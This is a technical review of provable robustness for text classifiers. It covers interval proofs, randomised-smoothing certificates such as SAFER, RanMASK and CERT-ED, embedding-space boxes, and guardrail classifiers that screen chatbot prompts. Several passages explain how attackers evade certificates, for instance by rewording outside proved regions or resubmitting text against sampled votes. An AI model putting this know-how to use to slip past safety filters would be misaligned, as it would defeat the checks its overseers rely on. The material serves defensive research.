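Bouri and colleagues report large gains, up to 23.4 points over the Growth Bound Matrix, but these appear to come from a change in which inputs they count. They attack only inputs that the network first classified correctly, then compare the result with the matrix's scores on randomly chosen inputs, taken from the earlier paper. Multiplying the new scores by clean accuracy makes the two roughly comparable, as the table does for the PSO attack.

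| Data and network | Growth Bound Matrix | Tensor, as reported | Tensor, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 84.3 | 92.3 | 73.3 |
| IMDB, recurrent | 84.3 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 67.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, recurrent | 68.6 | 89.8 | 59.6 |

After the correction, the tensor does worse than the matrix in all four rows, and the same is true for the other two attacks. Much of the loss comes from a drop in clean accuracy, which fell from 72.8% to 63.3% for the convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers. The "90.7% certified robust accuracy" in the paper is again accuracy under the PSO attack, so, like the earlier 84.3%, it is not a certificate.

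### How large a network these proofs can handle

The classifiers with high certified accuracy are small. Jia and colleagues' classifiers have at most one convolutional or recurrent layer, followed by a network with 100 hidden units. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow convolutional networks and expected their bounds to loosen as layers are added. If each of BERT-base's twelve layers made the bounds twice as wide as necessary, the final bounds would be $2^{12}=4{,}096$ times too wide.

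Linear relaxations and zonotopes slow this growth, but they still seem unable to produce a useful certificate for a full-size BERT. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as "at a very early stage", six years after the first algorithm for it.

Pre-training makes the problem harder. The networks with the best certificates were trained to keep the bounds on their outputs narrow, but BERT's pre-training had no such objective. Putting a small provable classifier on top of a frozen BERT doesn't avoid the difficulty, because swapping one word changes BERT's output for every token, and the proof would first have to bound those changes. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box, so it can certify a model of any size if there is enough compute to run it many times.

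## Proofs by voting over random changes to the text

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into a voting one. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the existing classifier on each and returns the label with the most votes. The certificate covers the voting classifier but not the existing classifier on its own.

Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that the network answers $c$ on a random copy of the text $x$. When an attacker changes $x$ to $x'$, the copies change too. But if the random changes are drastic enough, most copies of $x'$ could just as well have come from $x$. Suppose this is true of all but a share $\Delta$ of them. Then, whatever the network does with the rest,

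$$|p_c(x')-p_c(x)|\le\Delta.$$

If "spam" gets 80% of the votes on the original email and $\Delta=0.25$, it still gets at least 55% on the altered email and wins. This argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the network.

The defender can't run the classifier on every possible copy because there are far too many, so they sample some and allow for sampling error. If the classifier labels 3,600 of 4,000 sampled copies "spam", the true share is at least 89.2% with 95% confidence, and the proof uses 89.2% instead of 90%.

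The methods below differ mainly in how they alter the copies. That choice determines $\Delta$ for each possible attack, and therefore the allowed set.

### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes each copy of the text by replacing every word with a random entry from that word's list of near-synonyms, which has up to 100 entries. The attacker may also swap every word, but only for synonyms from a shorter list.

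Say the defender's lists for "film" and "movie" share 95 of their 100 words. If the attacker replaces "film" with "movie", 95% of the random draws at that position could have come from either list. Write $q_i$ for the overlap between the list of word $i$ and the list of its worst permitted synonym. The draws are independent, so the overlaps multiply, and

$$\Delta=1-\prod_i q_i.$$

With two swaps and overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, $\Delta = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.145$. The winning label could lose that much and the runner-up could gain as much, so the winner needs a lead of more than 0.29.

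In a 231-word review, the average overlap would have to be about 99.7% to keep the product above one half. The method can still work on texts this long because of how Ye and colleagues build the lists. They start from a word, follow chains of synonyms as far as they go, and keep the 100 words closest to the starting point. If the whole chain has fewer than 100 words, every word in it gets the same list, so the overlap is exactly 1 and a swap has no effect on the vote. Only words in long chains reduce the product.

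Longer lists overlap more, but they include words that are further from the original in meaning. With 20 words per list, a convolutional network on IMDB had a certified accuracy of 65.6% and got 88.5% of unaltered reviews right. With 100 words, the figures were 81.2% and 88.1%. With 1,000 words, certified accuracy fell to 65.1%, because the copies were so garbled that the network got only 67.5% of unaltered reviews right.

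Ye and colleagues sampled 5,000 copies of each review and accepted a 1% chance of a false certificate, which adds about 0.046 to the lead the winning label needs. Under the same synonym lists, the interval method of Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 79.7%, so the two approaches perform similarly for a small network. Voting has the advantage of also working for BERT, which reached 87.4%.

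The method did much worse on Amazon reviews, where the classifier has to choose between five labels. The convolutional network's certified accuracy was 24.9%, compared with 14.0% from interval bounds, and both are too low to be of much use.

Ye and colleagues prove that no tighter limit on the vote can be derived from the vote shares alone.

### Masking most of the words

RanMASK, a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues, needs no synonym list. The attacker may replace a limited number of words with anything. The defender makes each copy by leaving a few random words visible and replacing the rest with a mask, a placeholder used in BERT's pre-training. If the attacker has changed only a few words, most copies hide them. *RobustMask* (2025) uses the same idea to protect search rankings, and argues that the few changed words left visible in a copy are usually not enough to fool the model.

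Take a text of $n$ words, of which $k$ stay visible in each copy, and an attacker who has replaced $d$ of them. Use the same random choice of positions for the original and the altered text. If that choice misses all $d$ changed words, the two masked copies are identical and the network gives them the same label. Of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible choices, $\binom{n-d}{k}$ miss every changed word, so

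$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If a text has 20 words and 2 are left visible, there are 190 possible visible pairs. If the attacker changes two words, 153 pairs avoid both, so the share of pairs containing a changed word is $\Delta=37/190=0.195$. The correct label is safe if it keeps more than half the votes after losing this share, so it needs more than 0.695 of the votes before the attack.

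| Words changed | Share of copies touched | Votes needed | Votes needed with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.695 | 0.621 |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.784 | 0.699 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.868 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| 6 | 0.521 | impossible | impossible |

Six changes touch more than half the copies, so even a unanimous vote can't prove that the label would stay the same. Leaving only one word visible would raise the limit to nine changes, but the network would have to classify the text from a single word.

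The third column gives the worst case, in which the network was right on every copy that shows a changed word and the attack makes it wrong on all of them. In practice, it would have been wrong on some of those copies even without the attack. Let $\beta$ be the share of those copies it got right before the attack. Only those votes can be lost, so the correct label loses at most $\beta\Delta$.

$\beta$ depends on which words the attacker picks, so *MaskPure* (2024) follows RanMASK in approximating it by $p_y(x)$, the network's share of correct votes over all copies. The share of votes needed then falls to $0.5/(1-\Delta)$, as in the last column.

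That approximation makes the proof invalid. Suppose the correct label has 65% of the votes on a text, and an attacker changes two words. Under the approximation, the correct label keeps at least 52.3% of the votes. But the network may depend heavily on those two words. If it was right on all 37 pairs that show at least one of them, and the attack makes it wrong on all 37, the share falls to 45.5% and the label can change. Attackers look for such words, so only the conservative form counts as a certificate.

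*MaskPure* reports results for RanMASK on AG News at several masking rates. With 40% of the words masked, accuracy was 96.2% and the median article was certified against one changed word. With 90% masked, accuracy fell to 91.1% and the median article was certified against five. An average article has 38 words, of which about four stay visible at 90% masking, and five changed words is the most the formula can certify for an article of that length. Certifying five would require 94.6% of the votes under the conservative form and 90.2% under the shortcut, so some of these certificates may depend on the shortcut.

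### Deleting words at random

The masking proof fails if the attacker inserts or deletes a word, because it assumes, like the interval proofs, that the altered text is as long as the original. *RS-Del* (Zhuoqun Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) solves this by deleting words instead of masking them. It deletes each word with probability $p$, and the network classifies the rest. This Huang group is not the one behind the simplex certificates.

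Random deletions can protect against insertions and replacements, which is easy to check one edit at a time. Let $\mu$ be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes for the original text.

If the attacker inserts a word, a copy of the altered text loses that word with probability $p$. When it does, the rest is a random copy of the original, so the share is at least $p\mu$.

If the attacker replaces a word, each random copy loses the replacement with probability $p$. Such a copy matches a copy of the original text that lost the old word, so it gets the same vote. The votes on the other copies may all change to a wrong label, so the correct label's vote share is at least $\mu-(1-p)$.

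If the attacker deletes a word, a random copy of the original also loses that word with probability $p$, and in that case it is a random copy of the altered text. So $\mu$ is at most $p\,p_y(x')+(1-p)$, which means the share $p_y(x')$ is at least $(\mu-1+p)/p$.

With $p=0.9$ and $\mu=0.8$, the three limits are 0.72, 0.70 and 0.78. Replacement is always the worst case. After $r$ edits of any kind, the share is at least $\mu-1+p^r$, and the label is safe while this is at least one half. The certified radius, meaning the number of edits the text can withstand, is therefore

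$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\mu)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

In the example this gives $\lfloor 3.39\rfloor=3$ edits. The text could withstand four edits if the attacker could only insert words, and eight if they could only delete them. The general proof matches copies using the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts.

Even with a unanimous vote, the certificate requires $p^r$ to be at least one half. This caps the radius at 3 edits for a deletion rate of 80%, 6 for 90%, 13 for 95% and 68 for 99%. Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the "words" are the bytes of a program. On their Sleipnir2 dataset, the median radius equalled the cap at 90%, 95% and 99% deletion, so only a higher deletion rate could have raised it, not a better network. At 99.9% deletion, the median radius was 688 bytes, but accuracy on unaltered files was 83.7%,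 compared with 98.9% without smoothing. At 99.5%, the certified accuracy was 91% against edits to any 128 bytes.

Long programs can lose almost everything and remain recognisable, but most texts can't. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, brought the method to text with RoBERTa as the network. They also improved the formula for tasks with several labels. The earlier radius requires the winner to keep more than half the votes, though in a four-way contest it can win with fewer. If $\mu_2$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, the new radius is

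$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log\frac12(2+\mu_2-\mu)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

With two labels, $\mu_2=1-\mu$ and the formula reduces to the old one. With a deletion rate of 90% and four labels whose shares are 55%, 15%, 15% and 15%, the old radius is 0 and the new one is 2.

With 95% of the words deleted, CERT-ED's median certified radius was 8 word edits on unreliable-news articles from the SatNews dataset. With 90% deleted, it was 6 on spam and on LUN, a second news dataset, but only 2 on IMDB. These radii are barely better than RanMASK's medians of 7, 6, 6 and 2 on the same four datasets, but a CERT-ED certificate also covers insertions and deletions.

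These certificates also compare well with the Lipschitz method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, which certified 38.8% of AG News articles against one character edit. The median CERT-ED radius on AG News was two words, and a single character edit can alter at most two words, for instance by splitting one word with a space, so about half of the articles or more are certified against any such edit. However, the Lipschitz proof is exact and needs one run of the network instead of thousands.

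### When a few edits change the right answer

Synonym lists limit what the attacker can write, but certificates for arbitrary edits do not. Certificates for arbitrary edits are therefore stronger against an attacker, but sometimes too strong for the task. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier is certified against any single edit to "He likes cat", it must give all three sentences the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

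Losing most of the words matters less in longer texts, where one word seldom decides the label, and in spam or unreliable news, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. The label of a film review can depend on a single adjective, and a copy that has lost nine tenths of its words often won't contain it. This probably explains part of the gap between IMDB and the other datasets.

The sizes of the allowed sets can mislead here too. Huang and colleagues count the texts each certificate covers, and the median for SatNews is above $10^{54}$. Nearly all of these texts are articles with a few random words inserted, which an attacker would have no reason to send. Jia and colleagues allowed far fewer versions of the median IMDB review, $10^{31}$, but these include texts in which every word with a listed synonym has changed. On IMDB, a certificate for two arbitrary edits doesn't cover a review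 with three words replaced by perfect synonyms.

### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate leaves a 50-word email with about 5 words and a 1,000-word one with about 100. The long email could lose many more and still be easy to classify. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with length. For a text of $|x|$ words it is

$$\max\left(p_{\min},\;1-\frac{k}{|x|}\right),$$

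so that a long text keeps about $k$ words on average, whatever its length. For IMDB, with a minimum rate of 90%, $k$ is 23, and a 1,000-word review loses 97.7% of its words.

This complicates the proof because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate, so the same shortened copy has different probabilities under the original and altered texts. Huang and colleagues calculate the lowest share the correct label could get by working out which copies the network would have to classify correctly to produce it. Because the rate depends only on length, they need to check only each combination of the numbers of insertions, deletions and replacements, rather than every altered text.

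A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and, for each group, searches for the best number of words to keep. The table gives the average certified radius in word edits, with accuracy on unaltered text in brackets. Yelp reviews have five possible labels.

| Dataset | No voting | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, 90% minimum | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | none (69.3%) | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
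| IMDB | none (93.5%) | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
| Spam | none (98.0%) | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| LUN | none (99.2%) | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

The paper's main claim is that the median certificate covers up to $10^{30}$ times as many texts as before. AdaptDel+ achieves this gain on the spam and LUN datasets. The simpler version hardly changes the median because it treats a text of average length exactly as CERT-ED does.

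Much of the gain on spam probably comes from deleting more words, not from matching the deletion rate to the length of the text. When Huang and colleagues raised the minimum rate in the simpler version from 90% to 95%, the average radius on spam rose from 6.25 to 11.58 and accuracy stayed at 97.7%. CERT-ED at 90% can never certify more than 6 edits, so the fair comparison would be with CERT-ED at 95%, where the limit is 13.

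### Noise added to vectors

The defender can also add the random changes after the words have become vectors. This is how randomised smoothing works for images. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, a standard result certifies all shifts of the vector shorter than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the winning label has at least 90% of the votes, the limit is $1.28\sigma$.

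*Text-CRS* (2023) applies noise of this general kind to the sequence of word embeddings and also shuffles their order. It aims to certify word swaps, reordering, insertions and deletions within one framework. Like other proofs about embeddings, its certificate covers a new word only if the word's embedding is close enough. Huang and colleagues argue that, measured in arbitrary word edits, the resulting radius is zero for any text longer than two words. They are promoting a rival method, and their test is harsh, because a certificate that covers all close synonyms but not every word in the dictionary can still be useful. Even so, "certified against insertions" has a much narrower meaning in Text-CRS than in CERT-ED.

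CISS adds its noise deeper in the network, in a latent semantic space where a hidden vector represents the meaning of the text. The Gaussian result then certifies a ball around that vector. To cover word swaps, the proof must also limit how far a swap can move the vector. This brings back the problem of bounding a network's output, at least for the part that produces the vector. Voting on altered text avoids this problem because the proof compares the texts themselves. Whether text decoded from a shifted vector falls inside any of these sets is a separate question.

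CluCERT (2025) extends voting to large language models. The basic argument still holds because it doesn't depend on the size of the network, but each vote now requires running a much larger model. If one answer takes half a second, 5,000 answers in sequence take about 42 minutes.

### What the certificates cover and how the classifiers hold up

The table compares the certified results. Papers on masking and deletion usually report a median radius. At least half of the test texts have a certificate at that radius, so the table gives "50% or more" for these papers.

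| Method and network | Allowed set | Dataset | Certified accuracy | Copies sampled per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER, convolutional | listed synonyms, any number of words | IMDB | 81.2% | 5,000 |
| SAFER, BERT | listed synonyms, any number of words | IMDB | 87.4% | 5,000 |
| SAFER, convolutional | listed synonyms, any number of words | Amazon | 24.9% | 5,000 |
| RanMASK, RoBERTa | any replacement of 2 words | IMDB | 50% or more | 5,000 |
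| CERT-ED, RoBERTa | any 2 word edits | IMDB | 50% or more | 5,000 |
| CERT-ED, RoBERTa | any 6 word edits | Spam | 50% or more | 5,000 |
| CERT-ED, RoBERTa | any 8 word edits | SatNews | 50% or more | 5,000 |
| RS-Del, convolutional | any 128 byte edits | Malware | 91% | thousands |

For RanMASK and CERT-ED, the 5,000 copies consist of 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to compute the radius.

On IMDB, SAFER's guarantee covers many small changes, while CERT-ED's covers a few arbitrary ones. SAFER's figure is much higher, but it applies only if the attacker uses substitutions on the list.

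Attackers aren't limited to the certified radius, so the voting classifiers' performance beyond it also matters. Huang and colleagues compared them with FreeLB, the embedding-space adversarial training method, on 200 texts per dataset. The CLARE and BAE-I attacks can insert words as well as replace them. The figures are percentages of texts still classified correctly after the attack.

| Dataset and attack | FreeLB | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel |
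|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 10.0 | 43.0 | 53.0 | 48.5 |
| IMDB, BERT-ATTACK | 6.0 | 53.5 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| IMDB, CLARE | 73.5 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 66.5 |
| IMDB, BAE-I | 73.0 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| Spam, TextFooler | 51.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| Spam, CLARE | 96.0 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 93.5 |

Voting defended against word swaps far better than training on shifted embeddings did. FreeLB did slightly better on IMDB against the two attacks that insert words, though with 200 texts a gap of five or six points could be chance. AdaptDel's larger certificates brought no visible benefit here.

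The proofs don't explain most of this resistance. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT, it changed about 6% of the words in an IMDB review, or about 14 words in a review of average length. The median CERT-ED certificate covers two words. The classifiers resist attacks because they have learned to work from a random tenth of the words, so they don't depend much on any particular one.

The test conditions also favoured the defence. Every query to a voting classifier takes 100 runs of the network, and each attack had a limited number of queries and limited time. An attacker with more time would probably do better. In the earlier CERT-ED experiments, the researchers stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. On SatNews, every CLARE attack on the voting classifiers ran out of time, so the 93.2% that CERT-ED scored there is its accuracy on unaltered text.

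### Costs

The first drawback is computing time. Certifying one IMDB review took 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED and 1.8 seconds with AdaptDel+, all on an Nvidia A100 processor. Deletion is faster than masking because the copies are shorter. Jia and colleagues needed five seconds for a thousand reviews, though with a far smaller network. A company can skip the certificates for most messages but still has to run the vote, because the network alone has no guarantee. With 1,000 copies per message, a filter has to run RoBERTa 1,000 times instead of once, though on shorter texts.

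Voting also lowers accuracy on unaltered text. In the CERT-ED experiments, the loss was 0.2 percentage points on spam, 1.5 on AG News and 5.2 on IMDB. On Yelp, where the classifier has to tell four stars from five, accuracy dropped from 69.3% to 58.6%. These networks had been trained on altered copies, and a network with ordinary training would generally do worse. Deleting less reduces the loss, but the certificates shrink quickly. At a minimum deletion rate of 50%, AdaptDel classified 94.6% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, slightly more than RoBERTa without voting, but its average certified radius was 0.34 words.

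The last drawback is a chance of error, which interval proofs don't have. The deletion papers on text use 95% confidence, so each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being false. The actual rate should be much lower, since most votes are not close to the limit.

A less obvious error can arise when the classifier is in use, because the certificate covers a vote over every possible copy, while the deployed classifier counts only a sample. Suppose an attacker uses the full certified radius and the correct label's true share falls to 51%. The certificate still holds, but a sample of 1,000 copies would give the wrong majority about a quarter of the time. An attacker who can submit the same text repeatedly may need only a few attempts. The defender can draw more copies, or certify a smaller radius so that the winner keeps a larger lead.

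## What a proof says about text decoded from a vector

A certificate applies to every text in the allowed set, however the attacker produced it. Suppose an attacker encodes a text $x$ as a vector $z$, shifts it by $\delta$ and decodes the result into a new text $x'=D(z+\delta)$. If the classifier $f$ has a certificate at $x$, then

$$x'\in A(x)\;\Longrightarrow\;f(x')=f(x).$$

This statement does not depend on the shift or the decoder $D$, so it applies equally to any text in the set, whether a decoder produced it or a person substituted synonyms by hand.

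If $x'$ is outside the set covered by the proof, the classifier may give it any label, so a successful attack there doesn't contradict the proof. Latent-space attacks therefore can't refute a sound certificate, but they can make it irrelevant if most of the texts they produce are outside the set and many of those fool the classifier. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

Researchers who run such experiments can quickly check whether a decoded text is inside the certified set. Checking it against a synonym set takes one comparison per word, and a standard algorithm computes edit distances almost instantly. If a text inside the set fools a classifier with an exact certificate, the proof or the software contains a mistake.

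### One sentence and three decoded versions

As an example, a classifier labels the 12-word sentence "The film has a slow start but the ending is really moving" positive and has a certificate for each of two sets of allowed texts. The synonym set allows "movie" or "picture" for "film", "beginning" or "opening" for "start", "finale" for "ending", "truly" for "really", and "touching" or "stirring" for "moving". It has $3\times3\times2\times2\times3=108$ texts, including the original. The second set contains every text within three word edits of the original.

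| Decoded text | In the synonym set? | Word edits | Within three edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie has a slow start but the ending is really touching" | yes | 2 | yes |
| "The film has a very slow start but the ending is really moving" | no | 1 | yes |
| "Despite dragging early on, this picture's final scenes will leave you in tears" | no | 13 | no |

Both certificates cover the text with two synonyms. The text with "very" inserted is longer than the original, so only the edit certificate covers it. The full rewrite shares no words with the original and takes 12 replacements and an insertion to reach, so neither certificate covers it, although the classifier may well label it correctly.

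The two certificates can't be combined either. "The movie has a very slow beginning but the finale is really touching" uses four listed synonyms and one inserted word. The insertion puts it outside the synonym set, and the total of five edits puts it outside the edit set, although every change is harmless. An edit certificate for the version with only the four synonyms would cover it, but that certificate must be computed separately because it doesn't follow from one for the original.

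"The film has a slow start but the ending is not moving" is one edit from the original but has a different correct label, like "He hates cat" in Huang and colleagues' example. The edit certificate guarantees that the classifier will still call this sentence positive, but it doesn't cover the natural paraphrase in the last row of the table.

### What can still fail inside the set

Many inputs have no certificate, so even a swap from the synonym list might change the model's label, but that doesn't mean a random swap is likely to. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the share of a text's allowed rewordings that a model labels correctly. By its formula, 738 random samples give an estimate within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Attacks on BERT succeeded on more than 89.7% of IMDB reviews by changing 4.5 words on average.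 Yet for over 90% of the sets of rewordings tested, the model resisted random allowed swaps with a probability above 0.9. A decoder that ignores the classifier would therefore probably cause few errors within such a set, while one that searches for errors could cause many.

Voting certificates also have an accepted chance of error. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) compares defences for which this chance ranges from 0.1% to 5%. The methods with the 0.1% rate sampled between 9,000 and 30,050 copies of each text.

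Exact proofs have no such error rate, but software still has to carry them out. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while the network computes with rounded numbers. A result very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore depend on which software runs the network. The competition penalises errors heavily, deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a right one.

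A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same for every rewording in the certified set, whether or not the prediction is right. If a filter labels a spam message as harmless and has a certificate for that prediction, it will also label every rewording in the set as harmless.

Texts that differ only by close synonyms can still have different correct labels. Casadio and colleagues give the example of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where changing "good" to "best" can change the answer.

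### The attacker's vectors and the classifier's vectors

Some certificates cover a region of embedding space instead of a list of texts. Let $E(x)$ be the vector that the classifier's encoder produces for a text $x$, and suppose the proof covers every vector within $\epsilon$ of it. The attacker shifts a vector in the space of some other encoder, where distances need not match those in the classifier's space. The classifier receives only the decoded text and encodes it again. The certificate therefore applies when

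$$\|E(x')-E(x)\|\le\epsilon,$$

and the length of the attacker's shift makes no difference.

For example, let $E(x)=(0.20,\,0.50)$ and suppose the proof covers changes of up to 0.05 in each number. The attacker shifts the latent vector slightly, and the decoded text loses the word "not". The classifier's encoder maps this text to $(0.31,\,0.50)$, outside the region the proof covers. A shift a hundred times longer might produce a faithful paraphrase that the encoder maps to $(0.23,\,0.48)$, inside the region.

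An attacker who steals the classifier's own encoder must still decode the vector into a sentence, which the classifier then encodes again. A decoder turns a continuous range of vectors into a limited number of sentences, so the new vector will rarely match the original exactly. The sentence may therefore fail to fool the classifier even if the original vector did.

Small balls around token embeddings exclude every insertion. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) reports that they can exclude even a related word when training has packed the embeddings too tightly. A sentence encoder is more promising because its output has the same number of values for any length of text. A region around the film sentence's vector could in principle contain the full rewrite, which no realistic synonym list or edit limit would cover.

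### How many sentences a proved region contains

Casadio and colleagues set out to measure whether such regions contain many real sentences. They call the underlying difficulty the embedding gap. Most vectors in a region correspond to no sentence, and an encoder may also put sentences with different meanings close together, so a correct proof about the region can have almost no bearing on text.

Their two classifiers filter messages before they reach a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which some laws require a chatbot to answer honestly. The other recognises medical queries. The datasets have 6,800 and 2,917 sentences. Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, turns each sentence into a vector, which the researchers reduce to 30 numbers. A network with 128 hidden units then labels the sentence, with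 about 94% test accuracy on both tasks.

The proof covers only this small network, but that is enough because the encoder always gives the same vector for the same text. If that vector lies in a proved region, the text's label is certain, without any bound on what happens inside the encoder. The drawback is that the only way to find out whether a text's vector lies there is to encode the text.

The researchers report two numbers for each kind of region. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the proof succeeds. Generalisability is the share of reworded sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region:

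$$G=\frac{|V\cap(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_l)|}{|V|},$$

where $V$ is the set of vectors of the reworded sentences and $S_1,\dots,S_l$ are the regions. The rewordings include typos, dropped or repeated words and changes of tense or word order. For medical queries, they also include rewrites by Polyjuice, a language model trained to produce variations on a sentence.

| Region | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical: proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
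|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube around each sentence, ±0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube around each sentence, ±0.05 | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around each sentence and its rewordings | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| One box around the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

A high proof rate can be misleading if the cubes contain few rewordings. The proof succeeded for 97.9% of the smallest medical cubes, but only ten of 11,209 reworded medical queries fell inside one. Cubes ten times wider have $10^{30}$ times the volume and contain a useful share of the rewordings, but most of the proofs fail.

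The boxes in the third row, which Casadio and colleagues call semantic subspaces, ease this trade-off. To build one, they reword a sentence several times, encode all the versions and draw the smallest box around the vectors. The box is wide in the directions where the rewordings vary and narrow in the others. They also rotate the box to fit the data, which removes some of the useless space in an ordinary box. For two points at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, a box turned by 45 degrees shrinks to the line between them.

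On robot questions, the boxes have about the same average volume as the wider cubes, so their better results come from their shape. The medical boxes have about 200 times the volume of the cubes but contain hardly any more rewordings, and their advantage is that more of them can be proved.

The percentages for rewordings count every region, including those without a proof. For example, 47.7% of the reworded robot questions fell inside a box, but the proof succeeded for only 11.7% of the boxes, so most of those questions probably had no guarantee.

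### Training on the boxes

Casadio and colleagues then trained the network on the worst point that PGD could find in each box. The share of proved boxes rose from 11.7% to 45.1% for robot questions and from 61.6% to 82.2% for medical queries, while test accuracy fell by about one point. Adding the rewordings to the training data as ordinary examples didn't help. The shares were then 11.3% for robot questions and 38.2% for medical queries. A network can label all of those examples correctly and still mislabel points between them.

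Training on the wider cubes, which needs no rewordings, worked nearly as well for robot questions (41.9%) but much less well for the medical boxes (66.2%).

The choice of proof software matters about as much as the training. On the same medical network and boxes, α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of the boxes safe, Marabou 82.2%, ERAN 57.4% and CORA 29.1%. A box without a proof may therefore still be safe.

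In their last experiments, the researchers added rewordings by Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, and discarded rewordings whose vectors were at too large an angle to the original's vector. The proof succeeded for 73.5% of the medical boxes, and 70.6% of 15,530 rewordings were inside a proved box. For robot questions, the figures were 21.9% of the boxes and 21.7% of 44,013 rewordings.

These pairs of numbers are close because the counted rewordings appear to be the ones used to build the boxes, before filtering, and a box contains everything used to build it. The figures therefore don't show how many new sentences the proved boxes would contain. The earlier test on robot questions is more informative because it used over 40 rewordings per sentence and the boxes were built from six, although the same kinds of program produced both sets.

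Larger encoders gave worse results. With a GPT-based encoder of 2.7 billion parameters, only 24.9% of the medical boxes had a proof, and the boxes in its vector space were more than 50 orders of magnitude larger.

An attacker would look for rewordings outside the proved boxes. The trained medical filter still classifies text there, but without a guarantee, and it missed about 5% of the reworded medical queries in the test set even though none were written to evade it. Casadio and colleagues didn't test sentences decoded from shifted vectors, so those sentences could land in the boxes more or less often than the rewordings they tested.

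### Sentences in the wrong box

A proved box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. For example, "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?", fell inside a proved box of questions about being a robot, so the filter is guaranteed to mislabel it.

Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error as the share of boxes that have a proof and contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. They measured it by rewording sentences from the other class and checking where the vectors fell. The worst result was 3 of 3,400 boxes, or 0.09%, and the medical boxes had no errors. They conclude that the problem is real but not severe. Such mistakes are also fairly harmless in their filters, because the chatbot only gives an unnecessarily cautious answer. In a filter that approves messages, the same error would let through a dangerous message that the proof covers.

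The 0.09% is probably much too low because it leaves out rewordings that lost their meaning while the researchers were building the boxes. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks what the chatbot is. Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions. One judged that 20% no longer deserved the original label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. Each box is built to contain its rewordings, including any bad ones that the filtering doesn't remove. With four rewordings per box, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong, about 59% of unfiltered boxes would contain at least one bad sentence. This is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and the annotators often disagreed about which sentences were wrong, but it is hundreds of times higher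 than the measured error.

Better proof software can't make up for a box drawn around the wrong region. The boxes grew out of *ANTONIO* (2023), a tool for generating such verification problems, and became a competition benchmark called safeNLP in 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the benchmark as one 30-dimensional box for each positive sentence, drawn around the vectors of its rewordings. It was still in use in 2026. Ladner and colleagues award points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, regardless of how many real sentences a box contains. That is reasonable for a contest between provers, but progress on safeNLP may not improve protection against decoded text.

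### Boxes around harmful prompts

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to guardrail classifiers, which screen a chatbot's messages for harmful content. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew one box around the vectors of 10,000 toxic prompts, or several boxes around clusters of them, rather than a box around each sentence. The vectors come from the last hidden state, just before the model computes its score.

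Only one weighted sum remains after that point, so interval arithmetic gives the exact lowest score in the box. The calculation is trivial even for a model with 8 billion parameters.

No arrangement of boxes passed for any of the three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues describe this as proof of "safety holes", but the classifiers had mislabelled some of the prompts used to build the boxes, with scores as low as 0.002. A box that contains a mislabelled prompt can never pass, so the result mostly confirms errors already found by running the classifiers on those prompts.

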